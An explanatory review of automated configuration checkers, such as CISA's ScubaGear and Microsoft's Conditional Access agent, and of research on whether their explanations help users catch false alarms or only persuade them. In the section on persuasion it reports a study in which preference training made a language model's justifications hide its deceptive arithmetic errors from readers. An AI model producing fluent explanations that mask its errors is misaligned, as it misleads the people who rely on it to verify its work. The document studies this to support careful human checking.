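# Automated checking of user-made configurations against best practices, and whether explanations reduce over-reliance

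## How an automated checker works and what it means to rely on it too much

An automated checker is a program that compares something a person has made with a set of guidelines and reports where the two differ. A spelling checker is a familiar example. Other checkers compare a prescription with dosing rules, a program with coding standards, a draft paper with a journal's checklist, or an organisation's security settings with recommended ones. *Configuration* strictly means the settings or rules that a user has put together, but it can also describe all of these. The user makes the configuration before the checker runs and decides afterwards what to do about each reported difference.

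Checkers raise false alarms and miss real faults. Many now attach an explanation to each report, in the hope that it will help users tell correct reports from incorrect ones. But explanations could also make users accept more reports of both kinds. There is little direct evidence, because few experiments have varied the explanation while a checker reviewed people's own work. Experiments on AI recommendations are far more common. In these, a participant answers a question, sees a model's answer and may then switch to it. They provide only indirect evidence about checkers.

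### One administrator's sign-in policies

Microsoft Entra is a cloud service that organisations use to manage accounts and sign-ins. Its administrators write Conditional Access policies, which specify users, applications and sometimes other conditions, such as device or location. Each policy also sets an action, such as blocking the sign-in or requiring multifactor authentication (MFA, a second proof of identity on top of the password). The policies interact, and the usual gaps in them are ordinary. In *Conditional Access Gaps and the App Back Door, with Brandon Colley*, Fernando introduces a consultant who has reviewed well over a thousand such policies and keeps finding the same few mistakes. One is an MFA exemption for people in the office that made sense years ago.

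Suppose an administrator has built a set of policies that includes that office exception and wants to know whether the set is sound. They can compare it with the baseline that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes for Entra, a numbered list of rules that is mandatory for civilian federal agencies and a reference for anyone else. The first rule requires administrators to block legacy authentication, meaning sign-in protocols too old to support MFA. The rule comes with a rationale (blocking these protocols limits the damage from stolen credentials), the date of its last revision and instructions for the setting.

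CISA's *ScubaGear* is the checker for the baseline. A script queries Microsoft's service for the current settings. A rule engine then compares them with a version of the baseline that programmers have written as code, and the tool writes a report. Each departure from the baseline is called a *finding*.

ScubaGear leaves the repair to the administrator, while Microsoft's Conditional Access optimization agent also proposes fixes. According to Microsoft, the agent runs every 24 hours by default. It scans existing policies and any users and applications added in the past day, looking for gaps and for policies that could be merged. For example, if eight users fall outside every policy that requires MFA, the agent proposes a change that would cover them. The administrator can read the reasoning behind each suggestion. According to Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional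 Access optimization agent*, the administrator can then apply the change, hide it for 14 days, or mark it as reviewed and do nothing.

The user builds a configuration. The checker reads it, matches it with a guideline, reports a finding, explains it and proposes a change, and the user then decides what to do. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the office exception shows how the reading step can fail. ScubaGear does not assess most of the conditions in a policy, and CISA warns that badly drawn conditions can open gaps in coverage. A location exception is a condition, so a policy could require MFA from all users for all applications, satisfy the rule as coded, and still let anybody on the office network in with only a password. A real fault that the checker does not report is called a *miss*. Microsoft's agent has limits of a different kind. A single run covers at most 300 users and 150 applications,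 and compares only four pairs of similar policies.

The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, a finding about something that is not a fault in its context. Microsoft recommends that organisations keep an emergency "break-glass" account outside policies of this sort, so that one bad policy cannot lock everybody out. A program that checks settings for the words "all users" would report that account as a gap. Guest accounts cause similar trouble. Microsoft describes the agent suggesting policies for guests who do not need them, and tells administrators to prevent this with a written instruction to the agent. CISA's *ScubaGear Configuration File* explains that a user can exempt particular accounts, omit a rule or mark a result as incorrect, but that omitting rules and overriding results can create blind spots. Suppressing a false alarm may therefore cause the tool to miss a real fault later.

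Security guidance also varies between sources and changes over time. When Entra rates a sign-in as high-risk, Microsoft's agent suggests a policy that requires MFA, while CISA's baseline requires blocking the sign-in. For a high-risk user, the agent suggests a secure password change, while CISA again requires a block. An administrator who followed the agent on both points could fail two of CISA's rules. CISA also keeps a list of rules it has withdrawn, with a note that withdrawal does not necessarily make the old setting a bad one. A setting can therefore depart from a guideline without being a fault, so anyone who scores a checker's findings as right or wrong has to decide whether to count departures or faults. Counting faults is more useful but harder, because it requires establishing whether each setting is a fault for the particular organisation.

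### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

ScubaGear is a fixed-rule checker. Someone wrote each rule in advance, the same settings always give the same result, and the reason for a finding is the rule itself. What ScubaGear misses is just as predictable, because it checks only what someone thought to code.

A trained model learns from examples. Developers might give it thousands of past prescriptions, some of which pharmacists had corrected, so that it learns to score each new one. It raises a finding when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Because nobody wrote a rule that the model could cite, any explanation has to be worked out from the model afterwards, for instance by estimating which features of the prescription raised the score.

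Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take both the guideline and the user's work as ordinary text. This lets them check things that are hard to reduce to code, such as whether a paper's limitations section really discusses limitations. They can also write an explanation and a correction for the particular case. However, a language model may misread the guideline or give different verdicts on the same work on different days, and its explanation of a finding, however fluent, may not describe how it reached that finding. Microsoft's agent belongs at least partly in this group. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), which did not measure over-reliance, classes it as generative AI. The agent may well combine coded rules with a language model, since its initial scan uses none of the units in which Microsoft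 meters Security Copilot, its AI service for security work. It uses those units only in later steps, when it weighs the customer's written instructions and prepares a suggestion.

Checkers also differ in what they do after they find a problem. ScubaGear only warns. Microsoft's agent proposes a change that the administrator can apply with one click. By default it also creates new policies automatically, but only in "report-only" mode, in which Entra logs what the policy would have done to each sign-in and enforces nothing. If an organisation connects the agent to its ticketing system, the agent can make a change automatically once somebody approves the ticket. A phone keyboard that replaces a word without confirmation goes furthest. The more a checker automates, the less a person has to do for a wrong finding to take effect. An administrator who must work out the fix by hand has another chance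 to notice that the finding was wrong.

A checker's usefulness also depends on when it comments. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a survey for Canada's defence research agency, separates passive checkers, which wait until the user asks, from active ones, which comment unprompted. In one study that Irandoust describes, designers used a passive checker too late, when the flawed part of the design had become hard to undo. Active checkers avoid this delay but can break the user's concentration.

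### What can come with a finding

An *explanation* is whatever accompanies a finding to justify it. The word covers quite different things:

- the rule that the configuration departs from, often with its general rationale;
- the evidence in this configuration, such as the names of the eight users whom no MFA policy covers;
- the expected effect, whether the harm from leaving the setting alone or the benefit of changing it (Microsoft's agent plots a policy's likely impact on a graph, with sample sign-ins behind the points);
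- the proposed change, with the altered lines highlighted;
- an account of how the checker reached the finding, which Microsoft supplies as a map of the agent's activity and a summary in plain language;
- for trained models especially, the features that weighed most, similar past cases, or a level of confidence.

These explanations are not equally useful for catching a mistake. An administrator can spot the break-glass account in a list of eight names. The rationale for requiring MFA is the same in every organisation, and it sounds just as convincing when the finding is wrong. Whether explanations inform or merely persuade depends a good deal on differences like this one.

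### Where the design came from

Expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, took a description of a problem and produced a solution, leaving a doctor or engineer to accept or reject an answer they had played no part in reaching. In *critiquing*, an approach about forty years old, the user goes first. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes how the user proposes a decision and the system then reviews it, pointing out risks, alternatives and possible improvements.

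Much of the early work was medical. Perry Miller's 1986 book *Expert Critiquing Systems* brought critiquing to a wider audience. Langlotz and Shortliffe had already adapted a consultation program to comment on doctors' own treatment plans, because competent users of such programs often had their own preferences. The hospital system HELP monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert when it detected a contraindication, though its builders did not think of this as critiquing. Outside medicine, CRITTER commented on digital circuits, and Gerhard Fischer built a critic for Lisp code. Hagglund considers spelling checkers a related kind of system, "algorithmic" critics that need no expert knowledge.

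One motive for critiquing was that a critic can be useful even if it covers only part of a subject. Irandoust gives the example of a program that can check spelling and grammar but can't write a sentence. This was a fair point in 2006, but language models can also write the sentence, so it doesn't apply to them. The remaining reasons for critiquing are that it leaves the user in control and that users may like it better. Hagglund recommends it even for systems that could produce the right answer themselves, because it makes user acceptance more likely. But aiming for acceptance is a problem for anyone worried about over-reliance, because users can accept wrong findings too.

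The early literature also distinguishes two kinds of critic, and the distinction is still useful for classifying checkers. A *differential* critic works out its own solution and reports where the user's differs. An *analytical* critic tests the user's work against criteria and constraints without producing a solution. Irandoust notes that differential critics do badly where several good solutions exist, because they report a sound but unusual choice as a departure. Users may also drift towards whatever the system would have done, which Irandoust thinks can promote overconfidence. Analytical critics, on the other hand, can miss problems. JANUS, a critic for kitchen layouts, had rules for undesirable arrangements of units and did not try to find everything wrong with a kitchen. ScubaGear is also analytical. A language model can work either way, depending on whether its operator asks for a better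 version or a list of violations.

Explanation was part of the design of critiquing systems from the start. Langlotz and Shortliffe, quoted by Irandoust, defined a critique as an explanation of the significant differences between plans. But according to Hagglund, most systems in 1993 relied on simple prewritten text. The rationales in CISA's baseline are still simple prewritten text, identical for every reader.

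### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

The terms for how users respond to advice come mostly from research on AI recommendations, so they need some adapting to apply to checkers.

*Trust* is the user's belief that the system is dependable, which researchers measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether the user follows the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. An administrator who distrusts a checker may still apply its findings because an auditor will ask about them, and one who trusts it may still verify every name on the list. Higher trust scores after an explanation therefore don't show whether users made better decisions.

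*Over-reliance* is following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice case by case, so a user who blindly follows a very accurate system is not relying on it appropriately, even if the results look good.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave an answer of their own before they saw the advice. That resembles a checker quite closely, with the configuration as the first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts what can happen next by whether the first answer was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person switched. Carried over to findings, the four outcomes look like this:

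| | User accepts the finding | User rejects the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Right finding (the setting is faulty) | Correct reliance: the fault goes | Under-reliance: the fault stays |
| Wrong finding (the setting is sound) | Over-reliance: a sound setting changes for no good reason | Correct self-reliance: the setting stays sound |

Acting on a wrong finding, the mistake in the lower left cell, is an *error of commission*. An example would be putting the break-glass account under the MFA policy.

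An *error of omission* is a fault left in place because the checker did not report it. It has no cell in the table, since there is no finding to accept or reject, but it still counts as over-reliance if the user took the absence of a finding as proof that nothing was wrong. In the older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe, a person and an AI system who agree on a wrong answer count as a case of over-reliance. The table's four outcomes come from the newer scheme, which leaves such cases out. An experiment on checkers that scores only the responses to findings will therefore record no errors of omission, whatever the participants did. Counting the leftover faults would not show that the checker caused them. The administrator might have overlooked the office exception even without a checker, so a researcher also needs a comparison group that works unaided.

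(Irandoust uses the same pair of terms for mistakes that practitioners make on their own and that a critic is supposed to catch. That is a different meaning.)

Two rates describe most of how users respond to findings: the share of right findings they accept, ideally 100%, and the share of wrong findings they accept, ideally 0%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies often make the same distinction by measuring reliance on desirable and undesirable outputs separately. A single overall acceptance rate is not enough, because it rises whether users accept more good advice or more bad advice.

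Calculating either rate requires classing each finding as right or wrong and each user response as acceptance or rejection. Real cases may not fit these categories. A checker may spot a real fault but propose a bad repair, or reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. An administrator may apply a suggested policy but exempt two accounts first. Raees and Papangelis warn that generative AI output often has no fixed right answer to score against, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for it.

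An interface can also make users more careful by adding a step that makes them think before they see or accept advice. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. Critiquing already does this in part, because users have to commit to a configuration before they get advice.

### Twenty settings

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two rates behave. An administrator has made 20 settings, 6 of them faulty. A checker reports 7 findings, of which 5 are right and 2 are false alarms, and it misses the sixth fault. We assume that accepting a right finding repairs the fault and accepting a false alarm spoils a sound setting. The number of faults left is then 6, minus the right findings accepted, plus the false alarms accepted.

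| | Right findings accepted (of 5) | Wrong findings accepted (of 2) | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 (60%) | 1 (50%) | 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Explanation X | 5 (100%) | 1 (50%) | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 |
| Explanation Y | 5 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 |

Explanation Y improves the configuration, leaving 3 faults where there had been 4, so a study that measured only the quality of the final settings would record a success. But over-reliance doubles, from one wrong finding accepted to two, and the administrator ends up with the same result as someone who clicked "apply" seven times without reading. Explanation X does better because it eliminates under-reliance, but it doesn't reduce over-reliance. An explanation that helped people catch false alarms would have to push the middle column below 50%.

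Y's benefit also depends on the checker being fairly accurate. If the acceptance rates stay the same but the checker raises 6 false alarms instead of 2, the administrator without explanations accepts 3 right findings and 3 wrong ones and finishes with 6 faults, the same number as at the start. With Y, the administrator accepts all 11 findings and finishes with 7. At 4 false alarms, the administrator finishes with the same number of faults with or without Y. This comparison counts all faults equally, but one wrong change to the break-glass account could do more harm than several small gaps in coverage.

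Even if the administrator responds perfectly to every finding, the total can't fall below 1, because the checker missed a fault. Neither X nor Y can explain that fault, since the checker produced no finding for it. The administrator might still find it by continuing to look, but the acceptance rates don't measure whether people keep looking after they have dealt with seven well-explained findings.

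## Why an explanation might help a user judge a finding, or only persuade

In the example of the twenty settings, explanation Y led the administrator to accept every finding, including both false alarms. Researchers have rival theories about why an explanation would have this effect, and about what it would have to contain to help the user judge findings instead. Most of these theories come from work on AI recommendations, and only the theory behind critiquing was originally about checkers.

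### Checking an answer without solving the problem

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI system answers that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can either believe the answer or solve the maze, in which case the AI has saved no work. If the system also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Some well-known problems in computer science are also much easier to check than to solve. Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours, so that no two connected points match, can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

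On this theory, an accurate account of how the system reached its answer may be useless to the person deciding whether to accept it. A full list of a large model's weights is accurate, but nobody could use it to check one answer. A route drawn afterwards would let the person check the answer, even if the system had found it some other way.

An explanation's format doesn't determine whether it helps a user judge an answer, either. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to check whether a review is positive, because the rest of the review may be damning. In the maze, a line that crosses a wall shows that one route fails, but another route may exist. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each of three exits to check which exit is nearest.

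Fok and Weld compared this theory with results for 29 tasks in earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better, and in the remaining three, they did better even without the explanation. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld could see the studies' results when they classified the tasks. Many of the unsuccessful tasks were predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which nobody could have verified at the time. The comparison therefore can't show whether a better explanation would have helped with those tasks.

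### When a check is worth the effort

Users who could check an explanation may still decide it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and tends to pick whichever seems to offer the most for the effort. They suspect that explanations often failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as the task. For instance, estimating the calories in each ingredient of a meal is hardly easier than estimating the calories in the whole meal. They expected explanations to help more when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to check and a right answer pays well, and their five maze experiments broadly supported this.

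A simple rule, made up here for illustration, shows how the trade-off might work with a checker. Suppose a user will accept a finding unless a check exposes an error in it. Let *q* be the perceived chance that the finding is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would expose the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong finding and *c* the cost of checking. Accepting without a check has an expected loss of *q* × *L*. Checking costs *c* and leaves only the errors that the check fails to expose, an expected loss of *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The user should therefore check when

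*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With invented numbers, and time as the measure of loss, the same finding can come out either way:

| What the user sees | *q* | *d* | *L* | Expected gain from checking | *c* | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finding alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 min | 3 min | 5 min | No |
| Plus the quoted rule and a pointer to the exact setting | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 min | 3 min | 2 min | Yes |
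| Plus persuasive prose | 0.03 | 0.5 | 60 min | 0.9 min | 2 min | No |

The first addition makes checking faster, and the second makes it seem unnecessary. But *q* is only the user's estimate. If one finding in ten is still wrong, a check takes 2 minutes and saves 3 on average, so a user who skips it loses an average of one minute per finding. That user also accepts every wrong finding, half of which a check would catch.

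Published models have a similar structure. In Kuhle (2026), *AI-Augmented Research*, readers can ignore a research paper, verify it or trust it. They verify rather than trust when the expected damage from an error exceeds the cost of checking. Kuhle also allows for checks that catch only some errors, and comparing the payoffs then gives the inequality above. Because readers can also ignore papers, an option the simple rule leaves out, they verify only papers whose authors have middling reputations, ignoring the worst and trusting the best. If people treat checkers the same way, they will give a very accurate checker little scrutiny and ignore all of a poor one's findings, including the correct ones. The cost of checking also rises in the model as more papers compete for the same attention. By analogy, each check costs more in a report with seventy findings than in one with seven.

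A user who judges the odds correctly can also stop checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can delegate a task to an AI system and choose how carefully to verify the result. In their model, a slight difference in the ability to detect errors can determine whether a worker verifies results or accepts everything. The worker's losses may also differ from the employer's. For an administrator, *L* might be an hour spent reversing a bad change, while the organisation also loses the time of everybody who couldn't sign in. Skipping the check could then make sense for the administrator but not for the organisation.

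This complicates the definition of over-reliance. Anyone who follows the rule will sometimes accept a wrong finding, and a case-by-case count includes each one as over-reliance. Fok and Weld object to judging people by hindsight and would rather ask whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right. The count is still the way to find out how many wrong findings get through, but it doesn't show that the user was careless.

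### When the explanation is taken as a sign of competence

The persuasion theory is that people lower their estimate of *q* because there is an explanation, or because it is long or well written, whether or not it contains evidence about the case. Each of these effects has some support, although much of it concerns trust or confidence rather than reliance.

In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people reported more trust in an optimisation system when it gave explanations. The format, whether pictures, rules or ordinary text, made no significant difference. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Most participants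 lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little besides the prose to judge by.

The same experiments also suggest that wording can help people judge answers. When the researchers worded the explanations to sound less certain where the model's internal confidence was low, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The effect of fluency is harder to isolate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measure how often a reader judges an answer correctly after reading its justification. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that were easy or hard to judge from the answer alone, so a reader who accepts everything gets only 0.5. They tested a small language model at successive stages of its training. After a stage that taught it to produce answers people prefer, readers became worse at catching its most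 deceptive errors in school arithmetic, and the score for those cases fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suggest that smoother writing had hidden the signs of error. The readers in this test were language models, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 students in a separate comparison. Rewording the justifications did not help, but adding outside information, such as the result of a fact-check, did.

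Longer explanations don't always persuade. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or too complex.

It is also unclear whether people who trust a system check it less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable link between trust and how often they said they double-checked answers (a correlation of 0.01). However, the survey used one question for each and asked about chatbots in general, while *q* concerns a particular finding. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did find a link. Participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations more, while those who trusted it less used the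 underlying evidence more. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations were small, and this comment suggests that distrust led people to check the evidence, rather than the evidence making them distrustful.

People may decide faster because checking has become easier or because they have stopped checking, so faster decisions don't prove that checking is easier. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for judging an AI's answers about a document: passages retrieved from the document, and explanations written by a language model. Both made people faster without making them less accurate overall. But compared with having only the document, the explanations increased reliance, while the passages reduced it so much that people tended to reject right answers.

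In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbot errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) similarly distinguish sources, which make an answer easier to verify, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete. This would fit a result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where participants who saw explanations relied more on both right and wrong answers and were less likely to ask a follow-up question.

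### Judging a comment on one's own work

When a system critiques a user's solution, the user has already worked on the problem. An administrator who wrote a policy knows what it was for and can compare a finding with that purpose. Someone who receives a recommendation would have to reconstruct the problem first. In the inequality, this prior work should lower *c* and raise *d*. Irandoust adds that users who remain responsible for the solution stay vigilant, and suggests this is probably why a critic led to fewer mistakes than a more automated program in a difficult case of antibody identification.

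That advantage depends on what the user knows. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, separate knowledge that experts have but overlook from knowledge they never had. A critic can remind them of the first kind but has to teach the second on the spot. An administrator who has never heard of legacy authentication can't judge a finding about it, even when the finding concerns a policy they wrote. The misunderstanding that caused the fault may also make a correct finding look wrong. Critiquing doesn't exclude persuasion either, since Silverman and Wenig list the ability to argue a viewpoint and persuade users among the features of an expert critic.

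The more serious objection is that users may trust the checker too readily when it reports nothing. Irandoust cites research by Klaczynski and colleagues in which people closely examined information that threatened their beliefs, sometimes to refute it, but accepted agreeable information with little scrutiny. A finding threatens the user's belief that the work is sound, while a report of no problems supports it. Critiquing could therefore protect people from acting on wrong findings (errors of commission) but make them more likely to miss problems the checker doesn't report (errors of omission). It might also make them reject correct findings about work they are attached to.

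When a checker reports nothing, that is often weak evidence that the configuration has no problems. HYDRA, a kitchen-design critic described by Irandoust, helped both amateurs and professionals, but it had only 24 rules and could not report problems outside them. Checking silence also takes a lot of work. The user has no quoted rule or pointer to a setting, so *c* becomes the effort of searching the whole configuration. A list of what the checker did not examine would at least narrow the search.

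### Confirming a rule and confirming that it applies

The obvious explanation for a guideline checker to give is a citation. The user can open CISA's baseline, find the rule and see that the checker quoted it correctly. This confirms only that the rule exists, so although it resembles the easy verification that Fok and Weld recommend, it doesn't verify the finding. The finding is right only if the setting departs from the rule and the rule applies in the user's organisation.

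Rules have exceptions that a checker may miss. The spelling rule "i before e, except after c" works for "receive" but not for "heir", as Silverman and Wenig point out. A checker that applied it strictly would flag a correct word and could cite a familiar rule in support. In one of Irandoust's examples, a kitchen critic should recommend putting the dishwasher to the right of the sink only if the user is not left-handed, but the floor plan doesn't show handedness. The emergency break-glass account is a similar exception to the rule about MFA.

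Irandoust describes a medical simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues that gives a rough idea of how much missing context can matter. Human reviewers commented on general practitioners' decisions in 87 visits and made 90 requests for further information. The doctors answered 64% of the requests. With this new information, the reviewers changed 26% of their comments and added 15 new ones. The reviewers were people, not software, and a comment that changed was not necessarily wrong before.

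Research on group problem-solving helps explain why citing a guideline isn't enough for a user to judge a finding. Fok and Weld draw on work by Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who set out the conditions under which one person can demonstrate an answer to another. The two must share a system of concepts and have enough information to solve the problem. The listener must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the speaker must have the ability, motivation and time to show it. A published guideline provides the shared concepts, but not the information about a particular account in a particular organisation.

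*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines a formal limit on how much an explanation could help an ideal decision-maker. The limit is the expected score with all the recorded features of the case, minus the expected score with only general background knowledge. If the settings don't record why an account exists, an explanation drawn from the settings alone can't establish whether the account's exemption is legitimate. But an explanation that names the account may remind the administrator of the reason.

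Suppose that *q* is still 0.1, *L* is still 60 minutes, and nearly all false alarms cite genuine rules. Looking up the rule takes 1 minute but exposes only 5% of errors, for an expected gain of 0.3 minutes. Asking the colleague who created the account would expose 80% of errors, for an expected gain of 4.8 minutes, but takes 15 minutes. Neither check is worthwhile, because each takes longer than its expected gain. If the explanation shows the account's name, its stated purpose and its last sign-in, the second check might take only 3 minutes, which would make it worthwhile. Even at 15 minutes, it would be worthwhile if a mistake could waste a full working day, because raising *L* to 480 minutes raises the expected gain to 38.4 minutes.

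Another risk of the easy check is that someone who looks up the rule and sees that it exists may feel they have verified the finding, and lower *q* accordingly. In that case the citation has persuaded them, even though they did check something.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Comparing how often people accept right and wrong advice can help distinguish these theories. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured both rates using AI answers to exam problems that most participants could not solve with confidence. With no explanation, people accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. An explanation arguing that the answer was correct raised these figures to 74% and 58%. An explanation arguing both for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 68% but lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%,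 as would be expected if people were using it to judge the answer.

Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". Their results are less clear-cut than that description, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and each group had only 25 people.

For findings from a checker, the theories lead to these predictions:

| Change to the experiment | If users weigh the cost of verifying | If explanations mainly persuade |
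|---|---|---|
| Add a general rationale with no facts about the case | Little change | Users accept more right and wrong findings |
| Add facts that expose false alarms | Users accept fewer wrong findings | Users accept more of both |
| Lengthen or polish the text without adding facts | No improvement, and perhaps fewer checks because reading takes longer | Users accept more of both, unless the length puts them off |
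| Raise the penalty for a wrong change | Users check more and accept fewer wrong findings | Little change |

An explanation may both help a user judge a finding and persuade them to accept it, so a real result could fall between the table's two columns. Acceptance rates also can't distinguish a user who checked and missed the error from one who never looked. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately. They note that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured the earlier steps. In a study of a configuration checker, researchers could log whether the user opened the setting before accepting the change.

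Researchers could plant two kinds of false alarm to test separately whether users can tell if a rule exists and if it applies. Some would misquote the guideline, and others would quote it correctly in a case where it doesn't apply. A link to the guideline should help users reject the misquotations, but it should help little with the others unless it comes with facts about the case.

The critiquing theory predicts that people will reject more false alarms about a configuration they made than about one they were given. This advantage should shrink when they lack the relevant knowledge. If users take the absence of warnings as a sign that nothing is wrong, people with a checker will find fewer of the faults it cannot detect than people without one.

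## Tests of whether checkers find real faults and give true reasons

The harm from accepting every finding depends on how many are wrong, as the example of the twenty settings showed. Researchers can estimate a checker's error rate by testing it without users, but these tests give no direct evidence about reliance because nobody in them accepts or rejects a finding.

A checker can produce a wrong finding for three reasons. Its builders may have turned the guideline into a bad rule, or let a good rule go out of date. The checker may misread the configuration. Or the rule and the reading may both be right, but the rule doesn't fit the particular organisation or patient.

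### Turning a guideline into rules

Clinical guidelines leave out what doctors already know, so a program that applies them has to be given that knowledge separately. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem in ASTI, a French system that comments on doctors' prescriptions. The researchers took 130 recommendations from five guidelines, on high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, smoking, abnormal blood fats and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and wrote them out by hand in a structured form. They added eight general principles and used a program to expand the result into 403 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then criticise".

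There are more rules than recommendations partly because a doctor can depart from one recommendation in several ways. Suppose the guideline recommends metformin first and a second drug only if metformin fails. A doctor who starts with the second drug and a doctor who starts with something else should both switch to metformin, but for different reasons. An earlier version of ASTI was a differential critic, meaning that it worked out the recommended treatments and raised an alert if the doctor's choice was not among them. It detected departures well, but it could explain only that metformin was recommended, not what was wrong with the doctor's choice.

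The eight principles cover medical common sense, such as that a doctor can lower the dose of a drug that a patient tolerates badly. Guidelines don't explain this, but a checker needs to know it to judge the prescription. The principle that a doctor should continue an effective, well-tolerated treatment still failed for 12 of the 113 recommended treatments.

By the end of development the rules passed all 2,392 of the team's test cases, but two other checks exposed errors. The team used a program to reconstruct decision trees from the system's behaviour, and noticed that the system treated drugs called fibrates as less effective than statins for all abnormal blood fats. That is true for high cholesterol but not for high triglycerides, so the recommendation was missing a condition. A physician who compared the rules with the guidelines found two more errors in the section on blood fats, and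 prompted three changes to the section on diabetes and three to the section on blood pressure.

The fibrate error would have been hard for a user to catch. ASTI's explanations usually quote the guideline, so a doctor who looked up the source would probably have found a real comparison of the two drugs, and would have had to notice that it didn't cover this patient.

Rules also become outdated. New evidence about one class of diabetes drugs required changes to two of ASTI's rules, which took only a few hours, mostly to update and rerun the tests. But somebody has to notice that a rule needs changing, and an outdated Python rule caused trouble at Google too. Some recommendations never became rules. The smoking guideline does not recommend hypnosis, but ASTI can't comment on it because patients' electronic records have no code for it. Lamy and colleagues also assumed the guidelines were correct,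 so none of their tests could reveal medical mistakes in them.

### Misreading the configuration

A language model can check settings without anyone writing a rule for each one. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models*, built a checker of this kind called Ciri, for the settings files of databases and other server software. It works in five steps:

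1. Ciri assembles a prompt from the file to be checked, a few example files with the right answers (ideally three faulty and one valid), and relevant lines of the software's source code. The prompt asks whether the file contains mistakes, which settings are wrong and why.
2. It sends the same prompt to the model several times, because the answers can vary.
3. It rejects answers that contradict themselves, such as "no errors" followed by a list of errors, and asks again.
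4. It takes the most frequent answer as the verdict.
5. It groups the reasons offered for that verdict by similarity of wording, and shows the user one from the largest group.

The model raised more false alarms when given only valid examples and missed more faults when given only faulty ones. With no examples, the share of Claude 3 Sonnet's findings that were correct fell from 57% to 20%.

Ciri's scores come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so they are now mostly of historical interest. With the best of eight models, Ciri found 45 of 51 faults that had caused real failures, while a conventional testing tool found 41. The researchers also planted faults in the settings of ten systems and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of findings that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect checker. The best F1 was 0.79 for deciding whether a file contained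 a fault and 0.65 for picking out the faulty setting. The model that scored 0.65 found 79% of the faulty settings, and 57% of its findings were right. A user who accepted every finding would have changed about three sound settings for every four faults repaired.

In practice the ratio could be much worse, because half of the test files contained a fault. On whole files, the same model found 85% of the faulty ones, and 75% of the files it flagged were faulty. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 28% of the sound files. If the two detection rates stay the same but faults are rarer, most findings become false alarms:

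| Files checked | Faulty files flagged | Sound files flagged | Share of findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 faulty, 500 sound (as in the test) | 425 | 142 | 75% |
| 50 faulty, 950 sound | 43 | 269 | 14% |

Accepting everything would then be a bad policy, even though the checker is exactly as good as before.

Ciri did best on faults visible in a single value, such as an impossible number in a network address, with an F1 of about 0.8. Its F1 was only about 0.3 for settings that depend on each other or on the software version. In one case, the models missed that a file set how often to renew security keys while authentication was switched off. The models also did better on settings that are widely discussed online, but raised more false alarms about them.

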